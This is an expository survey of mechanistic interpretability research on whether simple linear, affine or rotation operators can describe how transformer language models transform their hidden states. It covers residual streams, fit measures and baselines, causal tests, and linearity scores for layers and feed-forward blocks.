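# Interpretable transformation operators in transformer language model representations

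## Hidden states, layers and linear maps

An interpretable transformation operator is an explicit rule, short enough for a person to read, that maps one of a language model's internal vectors to another. Examples include adding a particular vector, multiplying by a matrix and rotating by a given angle. Training produces a very large set of numerical weights rather than rules like these, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer trained networks, look for compact descriptions of what the weights compute. Whether simple operators can serve as such descriptions depends first on the model's architecture. Large language models nearly always use some form of the transformer, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025) call the standard architecture in *Speech and Language Processing*.

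### Tokens, hidden states and the residual stream

A transformer language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a text, it assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. It first replaces each token in the text with a vector, a list of numbers, from a learned table. A series of layers then changes the vector at each position. The vector for one token position at one layer is called a hidden state. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* describes Domyn Edge, a small model from October 2026 with a vocabulary of 115,272 tokens, hidden states of 2,560 numbers and 36 layers. For a text of a thousand tokens, that model computes 36,000 hidden states, not counting the initial vectors.

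A layer does not replace the hidden state but adds to it. Write h(l) for the hidden state at some position after layer l, and h(0) for the initial vector. Then

h(l+1) = h(l) + attention + feed-forward

where the last two terms are vectors that the two parts of the next layer compute. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel. Each part of a layer reads from the stream, meaning that it multiplies the current sum by a matrix to get its input, and writes to the stream, meaning that it adds its output to the sum. The stream itself does no processing. The layer update is the difference h(l+1) − h(l), so the last hidden state equals the initial vector plus all the layer updates. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, warns that the equation is schematic.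 It leaves out normalisation and everything that happens inside the two parts, and in the usual design the feed-forward part takes its input only after the attention term has gone into the sum.

The residual stream tends to grow because it is a sum. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) notes that in modern models its norm increases with depth and each layer's share of it shrinks. Neighbouring hidden states then become more similar, as *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) notes for deep layers. A rule may therefore predict the next hidden state accurately while capturing very little of what the layer did.

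### The parts of a layer

Attention moves information between positions. It consists of several heads that work in parallel, and their outputs are added together. For each position, a head scores that position and every earlier one, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that sum to one. Softmax raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so scores of 2 and 0 become weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. The head then multiplies the hidden states by a matrix and takes the weighted average of the results. For instance, at the last position of "The capital of France is", a head may put most of its weight on "France", which moves information about France to that position.

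The feed-forward block processes each position separately. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix to get a longer vector (9,728 numbers in Domyn Edge), applies a nonlinear activation function, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the original length. The simplest activation function, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) rewrites the block's output as a sum of fixed vectors, each scaled by one number in the longer vector, called a neuron. Only these numbers change with the input. Many large models now replace the single feed-forward network with a mixture of experts, a collection of feed-forward networks with a router that picks a few for each token. According to Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro uses 16 of 896, plus two that are always active.

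The model normalises the input to each part. The common variant RMSNorm divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then applies a learned scale to each coordinate. Without the learned scale, the vector (3, 1), which has a root mean square of √5, about 2.24, becomes roughly (1.34, 0.45). The older LayerNorm subtracts the mean first and can add a learned vector at the end.

After the last layer, the model normalises the hidden state again and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which gives one score for every token in the vocabulary. A final softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Because matrix multiplication distributes over addition, Ferrando and colleagues can split any token's score into separate contributions from the initial vector, each attention head and each feed-forward block. With the final normalisation included, this split holds only if the number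 it divides by is held fixed.

The plain sum is the standard design, but some of the newest models depart from it. Attention Residuals, which *Depth Memory* (2026) sets out, give each layer a weighted sum of earlier layer outputs, with softmax weights in place of equal ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro has a version that works on blocks of layers. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a stream that consists of several parallel vectors, stacked in a matrix X, with the update

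X(l+1) = B·X(l) + C·F(A·X(l))

Here A blends the streams into one input for the layer F, C distributes the layer's output over the streams, and B mixes the streams. All three depend partly on the input. In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) caution that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not apply directly to models with several. They trained a four-stream model with 781 million parameters and set pairs of streams to zero. After they zeroed streams 0 and 1, restoring stream 0 alone undid on average 84% of the change in the model's output distribution, and restoring stream 1 alone undid 59%. The two streams overlap heavily in content but are not interchangeable, so an operator fitted to one would describe only part of the state.

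### Change across layers and differences between inputs

Researchers look for operators across layers and across inputs. Across layers, they study how the hidden state at one position in a single text changes from h(l) to h(l+1), or to the state ten layers later. Across inputs, they compare the hidden states for pairs such as "France" and "Paris", or "walk" and "walked", often at the same layer, and test whether one rule maps the first to the second across many such pairs.

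An operator across layers is a proposed summary of a computation, because the network computes h(l+1) using h(l). When a model processes "walk" in one text and "walked" in another, it computes neither state from the other. An operator that connects them summarises the geometry of what the model has learned, for example that the same vector separates many verbs from their past tenses. Success at one task is therefore not evidence about the other. Facts such as capitals fall somewhere between these cases, because a model that completes "The capital of France is" has to get from France to Paris within a single run.

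### Linear maps in two dimensions

The operators themselves come from elementary linear algebra, and a hidden state with two numbers, (3, 1), is enough to show them.

A linear map multiplies its input by a fixed matrix, so each output number is a fixed weighted sum of the input numbers. Doubling the input doubles the output, and the output for a sum of two inputs is the sum of their outputs. A rotation is a linear map that preserves lengths and angles. For example, a quarter turn anticlockwise takes (3, 1) to (−1, 3). Projection on the first axis takes both (3, 1) and (3, 7) to (3, 0), so the second number cannot be recovered from the result. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output, which is two for the quarter turn and one for the projection. Low-rank maps are common in large models. Elhage and colleagues report that an attention head usually works in a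 space of 64 or 128 dimensions, so once its attention weights are fixed, it acts on a residual stream of thousands of dimensions as a matrix of at most that rank.

Adding (1, 2) to the state gives (4, 3). This is an affine map, which multiplies a vector by a matrix and then adds a fixed vector. Here the matrix is the identity, which leaves the vector unchanged. The map is not linear because it moves the zero vector to (1, 2). Projecting first and then adding (1, 2) is also affine and gives (4, 2).

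A matrix for Domyn Edge's hidden states would have 2,560 × 2,560 entries, about 6.5 million, which is too many to read directly. Singular directions help by describing the matrix as pairs of input and output directions, ordered by how strongly the matrix stretches each input. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, as are the output directions. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (y/2, 2x) has two pairs. The stronger takes the first axis to the second with a stretch of 2, and the weaker takes the second axis to the first with a stretch of 1/2. The full map sends (3, 1) to (0.5, 6), and the stronger pair alone gives (0, 6), which is close. When a few pairs account for nearly all the stretching in a large matrix, a person has some chance of working out what each one does.

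The Jacobian extends these tools to nonlinear functions. It is the matrix of derivatives that describes how a small change in one vector changes a later one. For example, the function that sends (x, y) to (x², xy) sends (3, 1) to (9, 3), and its Jacobian at (3, 1) has the rows (6, 0) and (1, 3). This matrix predicts that raising x by 0.1 changes the output by (0.6, 0.1), and the true change is (0.61, 0.1). The prediction is less accurate for a step of 1, where it gives (6, 1) and the true change is (7, 1). The Jacobian is a linear map that depends on the point where it is computed, so at (0, 1) its rows are instead (0, 0) and (1, 0). In a transformer, the Jacobian of h(l+1) with respect to h(l) is the identity matrix, which comes from the running sum, plus the Jacobian of the layer update.

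### Features as directions

Individual coordinates of the residual stream need not mean anything. Elhage and colleagues observe that if the whole stream were rotated, and every matrix that interacts with it were rotated to match, the model would behave identically. Interpretability research therefore works mostly with directions. A feature is a property of the text that the model represents, such as "this is French" or "this noun is plural", and in the simplest case it corresponds to a direction v in the stream. Zhao defines the strength of such a linear feature as the inner product of v with the hidden state, which is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. For the direction (0.6, 0.8) and the state (3, 1), this is 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models represent features in this way, but some features do not fit a single direction.

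Models seem to represent more features than the stream has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The directions then cannot all be perpendicular, so they interfere. Suppose one feature has the direction (1, 0) and another has (0.6, 0.8). If only the second is present, with strength 1, the hidden state is (0.6, 0.8), and the inner product for the first feature is 0.6 even though that feature is absent. A feature's measured strength equals its true strength plus, for each other active feature, that feature's strength times the overlap of the two directions. The error is tolerable as long as few features are active at once and the overlaps are small. An operator that adds a vector to strengthen one feature also shifts the measured strength of every feature whose direction overlaps with that vector.

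A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to recover such directions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives a form in which an encoder turns a hidden state x into a much longer list of strengths, c = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc), and a decoder rebuilds the state as W_dec·c + b_dec. The columns of W_dec are the dictionary of feature directions. Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt state plus a penalty, a constant λ times the sum of the strengths, which pushes most strengths to zero. A larger λ gives sparser descriptions but worse reconstructions. Researchers label a direction by examining the texts on which its strength is high. A transcoder has the same form but is trained to predict a block's output from its input, so its features describe a computation and not just a state. Neither method guarantees that its dictionary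 matches the variables the model uses, and one concept often splits over several entries.

### The nonlinear parts

Much of a transformer is linear, including the matrices at the input and output of each part, the running sum and the unembedding. If every part were linear, the whole network would reduce to a single matrix and there would be no need to search for operators. Normalisation is not linear. RMSNorm gives (3, 1) and (6, 2) the same output, whereas a linear map would double it. Softmax is not linear either. Doubling the scores 2 and 0 changes the weights from 0.88 and 0.12 to 0.98 and 0.02, and attention then multiplies these weights by vectors that come from the same hidden states. In the feed-forward block, ReLU gives 2 for an input of 2 and 0 for an input of −2, but 0 for their sum, where a linear map would give 2. A mixture of experts adds discrete routing, so a slightly different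 hidden state can go to a different set of experts.

LayerNorm, attention heads and ReLU blocks all become linear or affine if certain quantities are held at their values for one input. Ferrando and colleagues point out that LayerNorm is affine if the standard deviation is treated as a constant, and an attention head is linear in the hidden states once its attention weights are fixed. A ReLU block is linear while the same neurons stay active. How well one fixed operator works across many inputs therefore depends on how much these quantities vary from text to text, which the architecture does not determine.

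Even a nonlinear map cannot, in general, compute h(l+1) at a position from h(l) at that position alone. The feed-forward block uses only that position, but attention also uses the earlier ones (*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, 2026). If "bank" is a single token, it has the same initial vector in "river bank" and "savings bank", but its hidden states differ after attention, so no function of the initial vector alone can produce both. An operator that takes one hidden state to the next can at best be right on average over contexts, unless it also takes the other positions as input or applies only to a narrow family of texts.

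## When a fitted map counts as an interpretable operator

Least-squares fitting always returns some matrix that takes one set of hidden states roughly to another. Whether the matrix describes anything the model does is a separate question. The inference from "this map fits" to "this is what the model does" needs four premises:

1. The map comes from a class that the researcher restricted in advance, such as linear maps of rank ten, and it predicts hidden states from texts that played no part in the fitting.
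2. It predicts them clearly better than trivial rules do.
3. When its output replaces the real hidden state, the model behaves as it did before.
4. A person can read the map's parts, and the reading correctly predicts the effects of new interventions.

Testing on new texts matters because large maps can memorise the examples they were fitted to. A full matrix for Domyn Edge's hidden states can match 2,000 examples exactly, even if the targets are random numbers. Testing on new texts reveals memorisation, but it does not reveal whether a map relies on correlations in the language itself. If "York" nearly always follows "New" in the data, a map that sees only the state at "York" can predict what attention brought over from "New", but it would fail on "the Duke of York". The test texts should therefore differ in kind from the fitting texts, not just be other sentences from the same source.

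### Fit and the identity baseline

Suppose a layer turns the hidden state (10, 0) into (10.5, 0.5). The identity baseline, which assumes that nothing changes, predicts (10, 0), so its error is (0.5, 0.5), which has length 0.71. The true state has length 10.51, so the relative error, the length of the error divided by the length of the true vector, is about 6.7%. One minus its square gives an apparent fit of 0.995, even though the layer added (0.5, 0.5) and the baseline predicts none of that change. Any map between neighbouring hidden states therefore has to beat this baseline.

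Explained variance is a stricter measure because it compares the errors with those of another trivial rule, which always predicts the mean:

explained variance = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the mean)

A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than predicting the mean, and a negative score is worse than predicting the mean. If a second text takes (9, 0) to (9.5, −0.5), the mean of the two new states is (10, 0) and the identity baseline scores exactly 0. But if the second text takes (−10, 0) to (−10.5, −0.5), the mean is the zero vector and the score returns to 0.995. Subtracting the mean helps only when the texts already have similar hidden states.

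Depth makes the problem worse for purely arithmetic reasons. In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) consider an idealised model in which every layer adds an equal-sized update unrelated to the others. Their similarity measure runs from 0 to 1 and ignores rotations. On this measure, the states after layers l and m (with l below m) have a similarity of l/m. The states after layers 31 and 32 therefore score 0.97, even though the last update is unrelated to all earlier ones. They also cite similarities above 0.99 between neighbouring layers of real models, which drop substantially when the running sum is removed.

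Scoring a map on the layer update removes this advantage, since the identity baseline predicts an update of zero and scores zero or less. Other trivial rules can still score well. In the first example, multiplying the state by 1.05 only lengthens the vector, to (10.5, 0), yet this accounts for half of the squared length of the update. I would not count a score of one half on such data as a discovery. A fair comparison also includes a rescaled copy of the input and the average update.

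### Behaviour after replacement

A fitted map may score well on a layer's update and still miss the part that determines the output token, because squared error gives every direction equal weight. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) found that a fixed linear map of the incoming state accounts for about three quarters of what a layer adds in a 12-layer model of GPT-2's design. Oskin attributes that share to general maintenance of the residual stream, which happens regardless of the next token. Very few components determine the token itself. The model still produced the same token when all but eight neurons or attention channels at a position were zeroed.

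The remedy is to put the map's output in place of the real hidden state and let the remaining layers run. Faithfulness is the share of cases in which the top token then comes out right. "Right" can mean the true answer or the model's own answer. If a model completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney", an operator that gives "Sydney" is right about the model and wrong about Australia. Faithfulness also ignores everything below the top token, so researchers measure how far the whole output distribution moves, usually with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

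KL(P‖Q) = Σ p · ln(p/q)

Here p and q are the probabilities that the original and the altered model give to the same token, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical. If the original gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the altered model gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the top token is the same but the divergence is about 0.23.

When a fitted map replaces a layer that has little effect on the model's behaviour, preserved behaviour is weak evidence for the map. Gromov and colleagues removed up to half of a model's layers with little loss in predictive accuracy. Removing a layer is equivalent to replacing it with the identity map, so the test should also include that map as a baseline.

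In a stricter, causal test, the researcher applies the operator to a hidden state and checks whether the output changes as predicted. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) shows that models with nearly the same outputs can respond quite differently to internal changes. McCann trained a transformer with about 104,000 parameters to track nested brackets, then trained four more from different random seeds with the same input and output weights. Three of the four matched the first model's output distributions to within a divergence of 0.0001, a limit McCann had set beforehand. But when McCann used the first model to predict the effect of replacing a component's output with its average, the predictions correlated with the measured effects in the other models at only 0.52 to 0.69, below the preset threshold of 0.99.

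A causal test is informative only if the operator could fail it. Within the first model, the same correlation was 0.9996, but McCann does not count this as evidence because the prediction method equals the measurement by a mathematical identity.

### How flexible the map may be

A class of maps that is too simple can miss information that the representation contains. For example, the feature "both numbers have the same sign" holds for (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but not for (1, −1) or (−1, 1). No weighted sum of the two numbers separates these cases, although their product does. A very flexible map can itself do the computation that the researcher then credits to the model.

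Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved how serious this fault is. They use causal abstraction, a framework in which an algorithm describes a network if interventions on the two have matching effects. The researcher chooses a reversible function, the alignment map, that rewrites the hidden state in new coordinates, and assigns some of these coordinates to a variable in the algorithm. The researcher then runs the network on one input, but replaces those coordinates with their values from another input. For example, adding 27 and 64 involves carrying a one and adding 18 and 11 does not, so swapping in the "carry" variable from the second sum should change the first answer from 91 to 81. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that give the output the algorithm predicts.

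According to the theorem, an unrestricted alignment map can fit any algorithm for a task to any network that satisfies five assumptions. The possible inputs are countable, every layer retains all the information about the input, and for each possible output, every layer has a hidden state that leads to it. The network also has room for the algorithm's steps in order, and it solves the task. Roughly, a complex enough map can recover the whole input from the hidden state, compute what the algorithm would output, and select a hidden state that makes the network produce the same output.

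The experiments go beyond the theorem, since some of the networks could not do the task. One task was to name the recipient in sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to". Nonlinear alignment maps reached 100% accuracy on Pythia language models with random, untrained weights. But in the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only as the model learned the task during training.

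This result favours linear maps, but the authors say they cannot turn that intuition into a formal argument. Allowing only linear maps may miss information that the model stores in another form, but without that restriction there is no principled way to balance accuracy against complexity. Researchers had met the same problem with probes, small classifiers trained to read a property from hidden states, and had not settled it.

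Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, compare the theorem to the triviality arguments of the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who argued that loose definitions of computation let physical systems implement far too many programs. Geiger and colleagues accept that even a contorted map shows implementation in a minimal sense, but deny that every such map explains much. A good explanation predicts what the system will do in unexamined cases, and they expect this of maps that use the network's own way of storing information. An experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this, because the nonlinear map's accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names absent from the fitting data. A more flexible class of maps is therefore easier to justify if they also work on new kinds of input.

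### Linear maps that pass by accident

Linear maps can also pass causal tests for the wrong reasons. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a made-up grammar rule in which the subject's gender decides whether the verb is singular or plural. Suppose the first number in each hidden state records gender (−1 for a man, 1 for a woman) and the second decides the verb ("is" if negative, "are" if positive). No later layer uses the first number. "The man next to the counter" gives (−1, −0.5) and "The woman next to the counter" (1, −0.5), so the model continues both with "is".

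Suppose we now propose the diagonal direction (1, 1) as the feature and replace the man's component along it with the woman's. The two states differ by (2, 0), whose component along the diagonal is (1, 1), so the man's state becomes (0, 0.5) and the verb becomes "are". The made-up rule predicts this result, although the model never uses gender to choose the verb.

The paper proves that an invertible linear map can always produce this effect under three conditions: one direction separates the inputs, another steers the output, and the groups are far enough apart relative to their spread. It also reports a case that researchers could easily mistake for a real mechanism. A benchmark had proposed the carry variable as a plausible part of how models add, and a version of it, located in Llama 3.1 8B with a slightly extended rotation, steered the answers as predicted. But when Sutter and colleagues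 deleted the two dimensions involved, the model got 98.8% of its additions right, compared with 99.1% before. This is strong evidence that the model did not need them, but not proof, because other components can sometimes make up for a deletion.

Makelov and colleagues earlier described a narrower version of the problem, in which the separating direction has no effect on the output. Wu and colleagues replied that an intervention is not wrong just because it passes through such directions. The newer objection does not depend on whether they are right, because it concerns two directions with unrelated functions. A useful check is whether the direction that separates the inputs also steers the output, as it did for genuine subject-verb agreement in number.

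### Coordinates are not unique

Interpreting a map's parts also requires a choice of coordinates, which a model's behaviour does not determine. McCann compared nine 70-million-parameter Pythia models that differed only in random seed. A sparse autoencoder trained on one model reconstructed the others' hidden states with negative explained variance in all but the early layers. McCann then used one batch of hidden states to fit a single rotation for each pair of models at each site, and explained variance rose to between 0.85 and 0.99. The rotations looked random, with an average distance from the identity matrix of 31.99, compared with an expected distance of about 32 for a random rotation in 512 dimensions.

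Some of this recovery comes from matching the mean and covariance alone. In the bracket models, an autoencoder reconstructed random noise with the right mean and covariance at 0.94 to 0.98, nearly as well as it reconstructed the rotated states. The rotation helped less on the harder test of whether individual features respond to the same tokens. In the Pythia models, it raised the average correlation from below 0.08 to between 0.25 and 0.44. A rotation thus explains much, but not all, of the difference between these small models, and McCann has not tested large ones.

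If a rotation R takes one model's coordinates to another's, the matrix A in the first model corresponds to RARᵀ in the second, where Rᵀ is the reverse rotation. For example, projection onto the first axis has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and a 45-degree rotation turns it into a matrix whose entries are all 0.5. The rotation preserves the matrix's rank and the amounts by which it stretches vectors, but not its individual entries. A claim that an operator has rank one can therefore hold across models, but translating a claim about a particular vector from one model to another also requires the rotation.

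The choice of coordinates matters within one model too. Oskin compared what components write with what later components read. The correlation was −0.02 when Oskin scored the writer through the unembedding and the reader in its own layer's coordinates, and 0.28 when both scores used the reader's coordinates.

### Linear readers and linear features

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that the architecture forces many features to be linear, because attention heads and the unembedding read the residual stream through fixed matrices. Their "invariant subspace" theorem applies to any feature that occurs in several contexts and that a linear readout along a fixed direction w recovers. If the feature has the same value in two contexts, their hidden states have the same inner product with w, so the difference between the states is orthogonal to w. For example,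 with w = (0.6, 0.8), the states (3, 1) and (1, 2.5) both give 2.6, and their difference, (2, −1.5), gives 0. What the readout recovers about the feature therefore lies in the same subspace in every context.

The proof is short because the definition already assumes that a linear readout recovers the feature. The proof therefore cannot show that all of a model's features are linear. In the more informative accompanying experiment, Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, with a small nonlinear network in place of the unembedding. The nonlinear network reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same hidden states reached about 20%. In some runs the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe then succeeded too. A model with a nonlinear readout can thus form representations that a linear readout could not use.

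The paper also claims that a token's hidden state points along the direction of its feature, so the hidden state of "France" gives the direction for the France feature. In Llama 3 8B, class names matched descriptions of their own class more closely than those of other classes in 86% to 98% of attention heads, depending on the dataset. This result is useful for finding directions, but it is much weaker than the exact proportionality in the theorem.

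A feature can be linearly readable even when the layer update that computes it is strongly nonlinear. Suppose x is 1 when one feature is present and 0 otherwise, and y is defined the same way for a second feature. A layer can add max(0, x + y − 1) along a fixed direction to signal that both are present. Later layers can read this signal with a single weighted sum, but no linear or affine map of x and y computes it.

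The theorem also does not apply where its premises fail. An attention head computes its scores by multiplying two hidden states together, so a feature that only directs attention need not have a linear form, as the paper acknowledges. In a feed-forward block, several neurons together can detect a pattern that no single linear readout would find. The theorem leaves out the final normalisation, which rescales the readout by a different factor for each text. Even where the premises hold, the paper does not establish when the subspace is a single direction, as an operator that adds one vector requires.

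## Linear maps fitted to single layers

The simplest proposed operator across layers is a single matrix that maps the hidden state before a layer to the hidden state after it, for any token in any text. No matrix can do this exactly, because layers are not linear, but the best-fitting one might come close.

### The linearity score

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, reported that it comes very close. They stacked the hidden states of many tokens before a layer as the rows of a matrix X, and the states of the same tokens after the layer as the rows of Y. They subtracted the mean from each matrix and scaled both so that their squared entries sum to one. The linearity score is then

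score = 1 − min ‖XA − Y‖²

where the minimum runs over all square matrices A of the right size and ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. This generalises Procrustes similarity, a measure of how well one set of points matches another after a rotation, by allowing any linear map in place of the rotation. Since the squared entries of Y sum to one, the score equals the explained variance of the best linear map, measured on the same tokens that determined the map. It was close to 1 in every model they tested, including members of the GPT, Llama, OPT and BLOOM families, and the paper's headline figure is 0.99.

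The same paper reports that the score drops markedly when Y holds the layer updates in place of the states, and it partly attributes the high scores to the small size of the updates. The connection is exact. Let U be the matrix of updates, so that Y = X + U before scaling. Whatever error A makes in predicting Y, the matrix A − I makes the same error in predicting U, where I is the identity matrix. The best map therefore leaves the same error in both cases, and only the total it is compared with differs:

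1 − (score for states) = (1 − score for updates) × ‖U‖² / ‖Y‖²

If the updates are a tenth as long as the states, the last factor is 0.01. A layer would then score 0.99 even if no linear map could predict its updates at all, and 0.995 if its updates were half predictable. So a score near 1 for the states mainly indicates that the updates are small.

*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) confirms that the updates shrink relative to the residual stream in later layers. It also finds that they are nearly perpendicular to the stream in the middle layers and point increasingly along it in later ones, so simply scaling up the residual stream vector predicts part of these later updates. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (November 2026) still cites the near-perfect alignment of neighbouring layers as a reason to treat each layer as approximately linear, but the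 equation above shows that this alignment can occur even when the updates are not linear at all.

The score's second weakness is that it is computed on the same texts used to fit the matrix, so a large matrix can score well by memorising. *MLLM-Microscope* (Mussabayev and Mussabayev, 2026) applied the score to two models that process both images and text, and found the text tokens almost perfectly linear. But it used only 1,563 text tokens, each with a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, so some matrix would have fitted them perfectly even if the targets had been random, except perhaps at the first layer, where repeated tokens can start from the same vector. The 21,964 image tokens are a better test, but even if one matrix were fitted to all of them, random targets would score about 0.19 (4,096 divided by 21,964).

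An earlier study of BERT, a transformer that reads text in both directions, had dealt with a related kind of inflation. Zhao, Pascual and colleagues (2021), in *Of Non-Linearity and Commutativity in BERT*, trained linear stand-ins for parts of each layer and measured the average cosine similarity between the stand-in's output and the real output. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Hidden states often lie in a narrow cone, so even two unrelated states can have a high similarity. Zhao and colleagues therefore subtracted the average similarity c of random pairs and rescaled the result:

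corrected score = (raw score − c) / (1 − c)

A raw score of 0.9 becomes 0.75 if random pairs already have a similarity of 0.6. On this corrected measure, the feed-forward networks were less linear in the middle of BERT than near its input and output. Zhao and colleagues then replaced these networks with their linear approximations, starting from the last layer, and fine-tuned the model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The model did about as well as when they removed the networks altogether, so the linear part of the networks apparently contributed very little to this task.

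### Fits to the layer update

Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, fitted linear maps directly to the layer updates of Mistral 7B, which has 32 layers. A linear map explained 17% of the update in the first layer, 45% in the sixth, 58% in the sixteenth and 93% in the last. For GPT-2 (124 million parameters), the figure was about 95% at all depths. These scores are inflated because they were measured on the same 8,192 tokens used for fitting, only two for each of Mistral's 4,096 dimensions, and because they count the average update as explained.

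Salfati also tested the maps inside the model by measuring perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to each actual next token. A model that always spreads its probability evenly over 40 tokens, one of them correct, has a perplexity of 40. Replacing Mistral's last layer with a linear map of rank 773 raised perplexity by 1.71, from about 11. That is a modest increase for a map with about 3% of the layer's parameters, but a matrix of rank 773 is far too large for a person to read.

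A linear map that fits a layer closely could still seriously damage the model's predictions. In GPT-2, two of the 768 directions hold 90% of the variance of the states after block 3. When Salfati projected the states in blocks 3 to 8 onto the 256 directions with the most variance, about 99.9% of the variance remained, but perplexity rose from 47 to 145. Keeping only eight directions preserved about 95% of the variance and raised perplexity to 3,441.

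Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, found something similar with affine maps fitted on 500,000 tokens between layers several steps apart. In Gemma-2-9B, the maps explained less variance as the distance grew from four to eight layers. They then trained sparse autoencoders only on what the maps failed to predict, and rebuilt each state by adding the autoencoder's output to the map's prediction. In Pythia-1.4B, the rebuilt states captured less variance than those from ordinary autoencoders (0.780 to 0.864, against 0.823 to 0.902). But when each autoencoder received intact states, the model predicted text better with the rebuilt states than with those from ordinary autoencoders. The part that a linear map misses seems to matter more for the model's predictions than its share of the variance suggests.

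### Feed-forward blocks

Feed-forward blocks are a fairer test of such maps than whole layers, because they do not use information from other positions. In *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, Whipp (2026) measured how well an affine map reproduces each of the 36 feed-forward blocks in three small models, each with 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers. Whipp recorded the input and output of every block for about 15,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, fitted the map on 80% of them and computed how much variance it explained on the rest.

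| Block | GPT-2 | Pythia-160m | llama-160m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.996 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| 11 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Whipp computed each map in closed form, using a formula that gives the exact least-squares solution without training. For block 1 of GPT-2, the exact solution scores 0.95, whereas a linear map trained by gradient descent reached about 0.25 after 3,000 steps. Gradient descent is slow when inputs vary enormously in some directions and hardly at all in others, as they do here. The BERT study may have underestimated linearity for the same reason, because its stand-ins were trained.

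The highest score in the table, for block 2 of GPT-2, is also the most misleading, because a few output coordinates with very large variance dominate the total. The median coordinate has an explained variance of only 0.16, and a rank-one map achieves 90% of the full map's score. Block 0 of Pythia-160m has a lower score, 0.92, but its median coordinate reaches 0.89, and a map needs rank 376 to achieve 90% of the full score. A person could read the rank-one map for GPT-2, since it consists of one input direction and one output direction, but it leaves most coordinates unexplained. The map for Pythia-160m describes nearly all the coordinates but is too complicated to read.

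Whipp next asked whether the part that the best affine map leaves unexplained consists of simple products, such as a signal that two features are present together. Whipp held that map fixed and trained a rank-16 bilinear term, which multiplies weighted sums of the inputs, to predict the remainder. The median gain in explained variance was below 0.01 and the largest was 0.13. The gain was unrelated to how nonlinear the block was (correlation 0.004 over the 36 blocks). Even the blocks of llama-160m, which explicitly multiply two projections of the input, gained little.

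This does not rule out quadratic structure in general. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) reports that full quadratic approximations explain well over 95% of the variance in the outputs of small networks that recognise handwritten digits. A full quadratic function of 768 inputs has 295,296 squares and products for each output, so a rank-16 term can express only a small part of what such a function could. The number of terms would also make a full quadratic hard to interpret.

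An affine map's explained variance did not predict how much perplexity rose when the map replaced its block, and some of the best-fitting maps were among the worst replacements. In llama-160m, which has a perplexity of about 41, replacing block 0 added 76, although the map's explained variance was 0.96. Adding the bilinear term to that map reduced the increase to 43 while raising explained variance by just 0.002. Replacing block 3, whose map had an explained variance of 0.98, added 40. In GPT-2, which has a perplexity of about 64, replacing block 0 added only 2.6, with an explained variance of 0.79. In two blocks of TinyLlama-1.1B, linear maps explained only 4% to 7% of the variance, yet replacing either block raised perplexity by at most 5.1.

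Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, replaced single feed-forward blocks with linear maps in six models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. In the middle layers, this usually raised perplexity only slightly. In GPT-2 Large, no replacement raised it by more than 3.7%. In Pythia-2.8B, the smallest increase was 1.9%, but replacing the first block raised perplexity by 513%. Even when the average increase is small, the increase at some positions can be large. In layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the replacement raised the loss (−ln p for the correct token) by 0.003 at the median position, but by 0.45 at the 95th percentile. Razzhigaev and colleagues had seen a similar long tail of errors in some layers of OPT-1.3B. A linear map may therefore describe a block well on most tokens and fail on the few where the block matters most.

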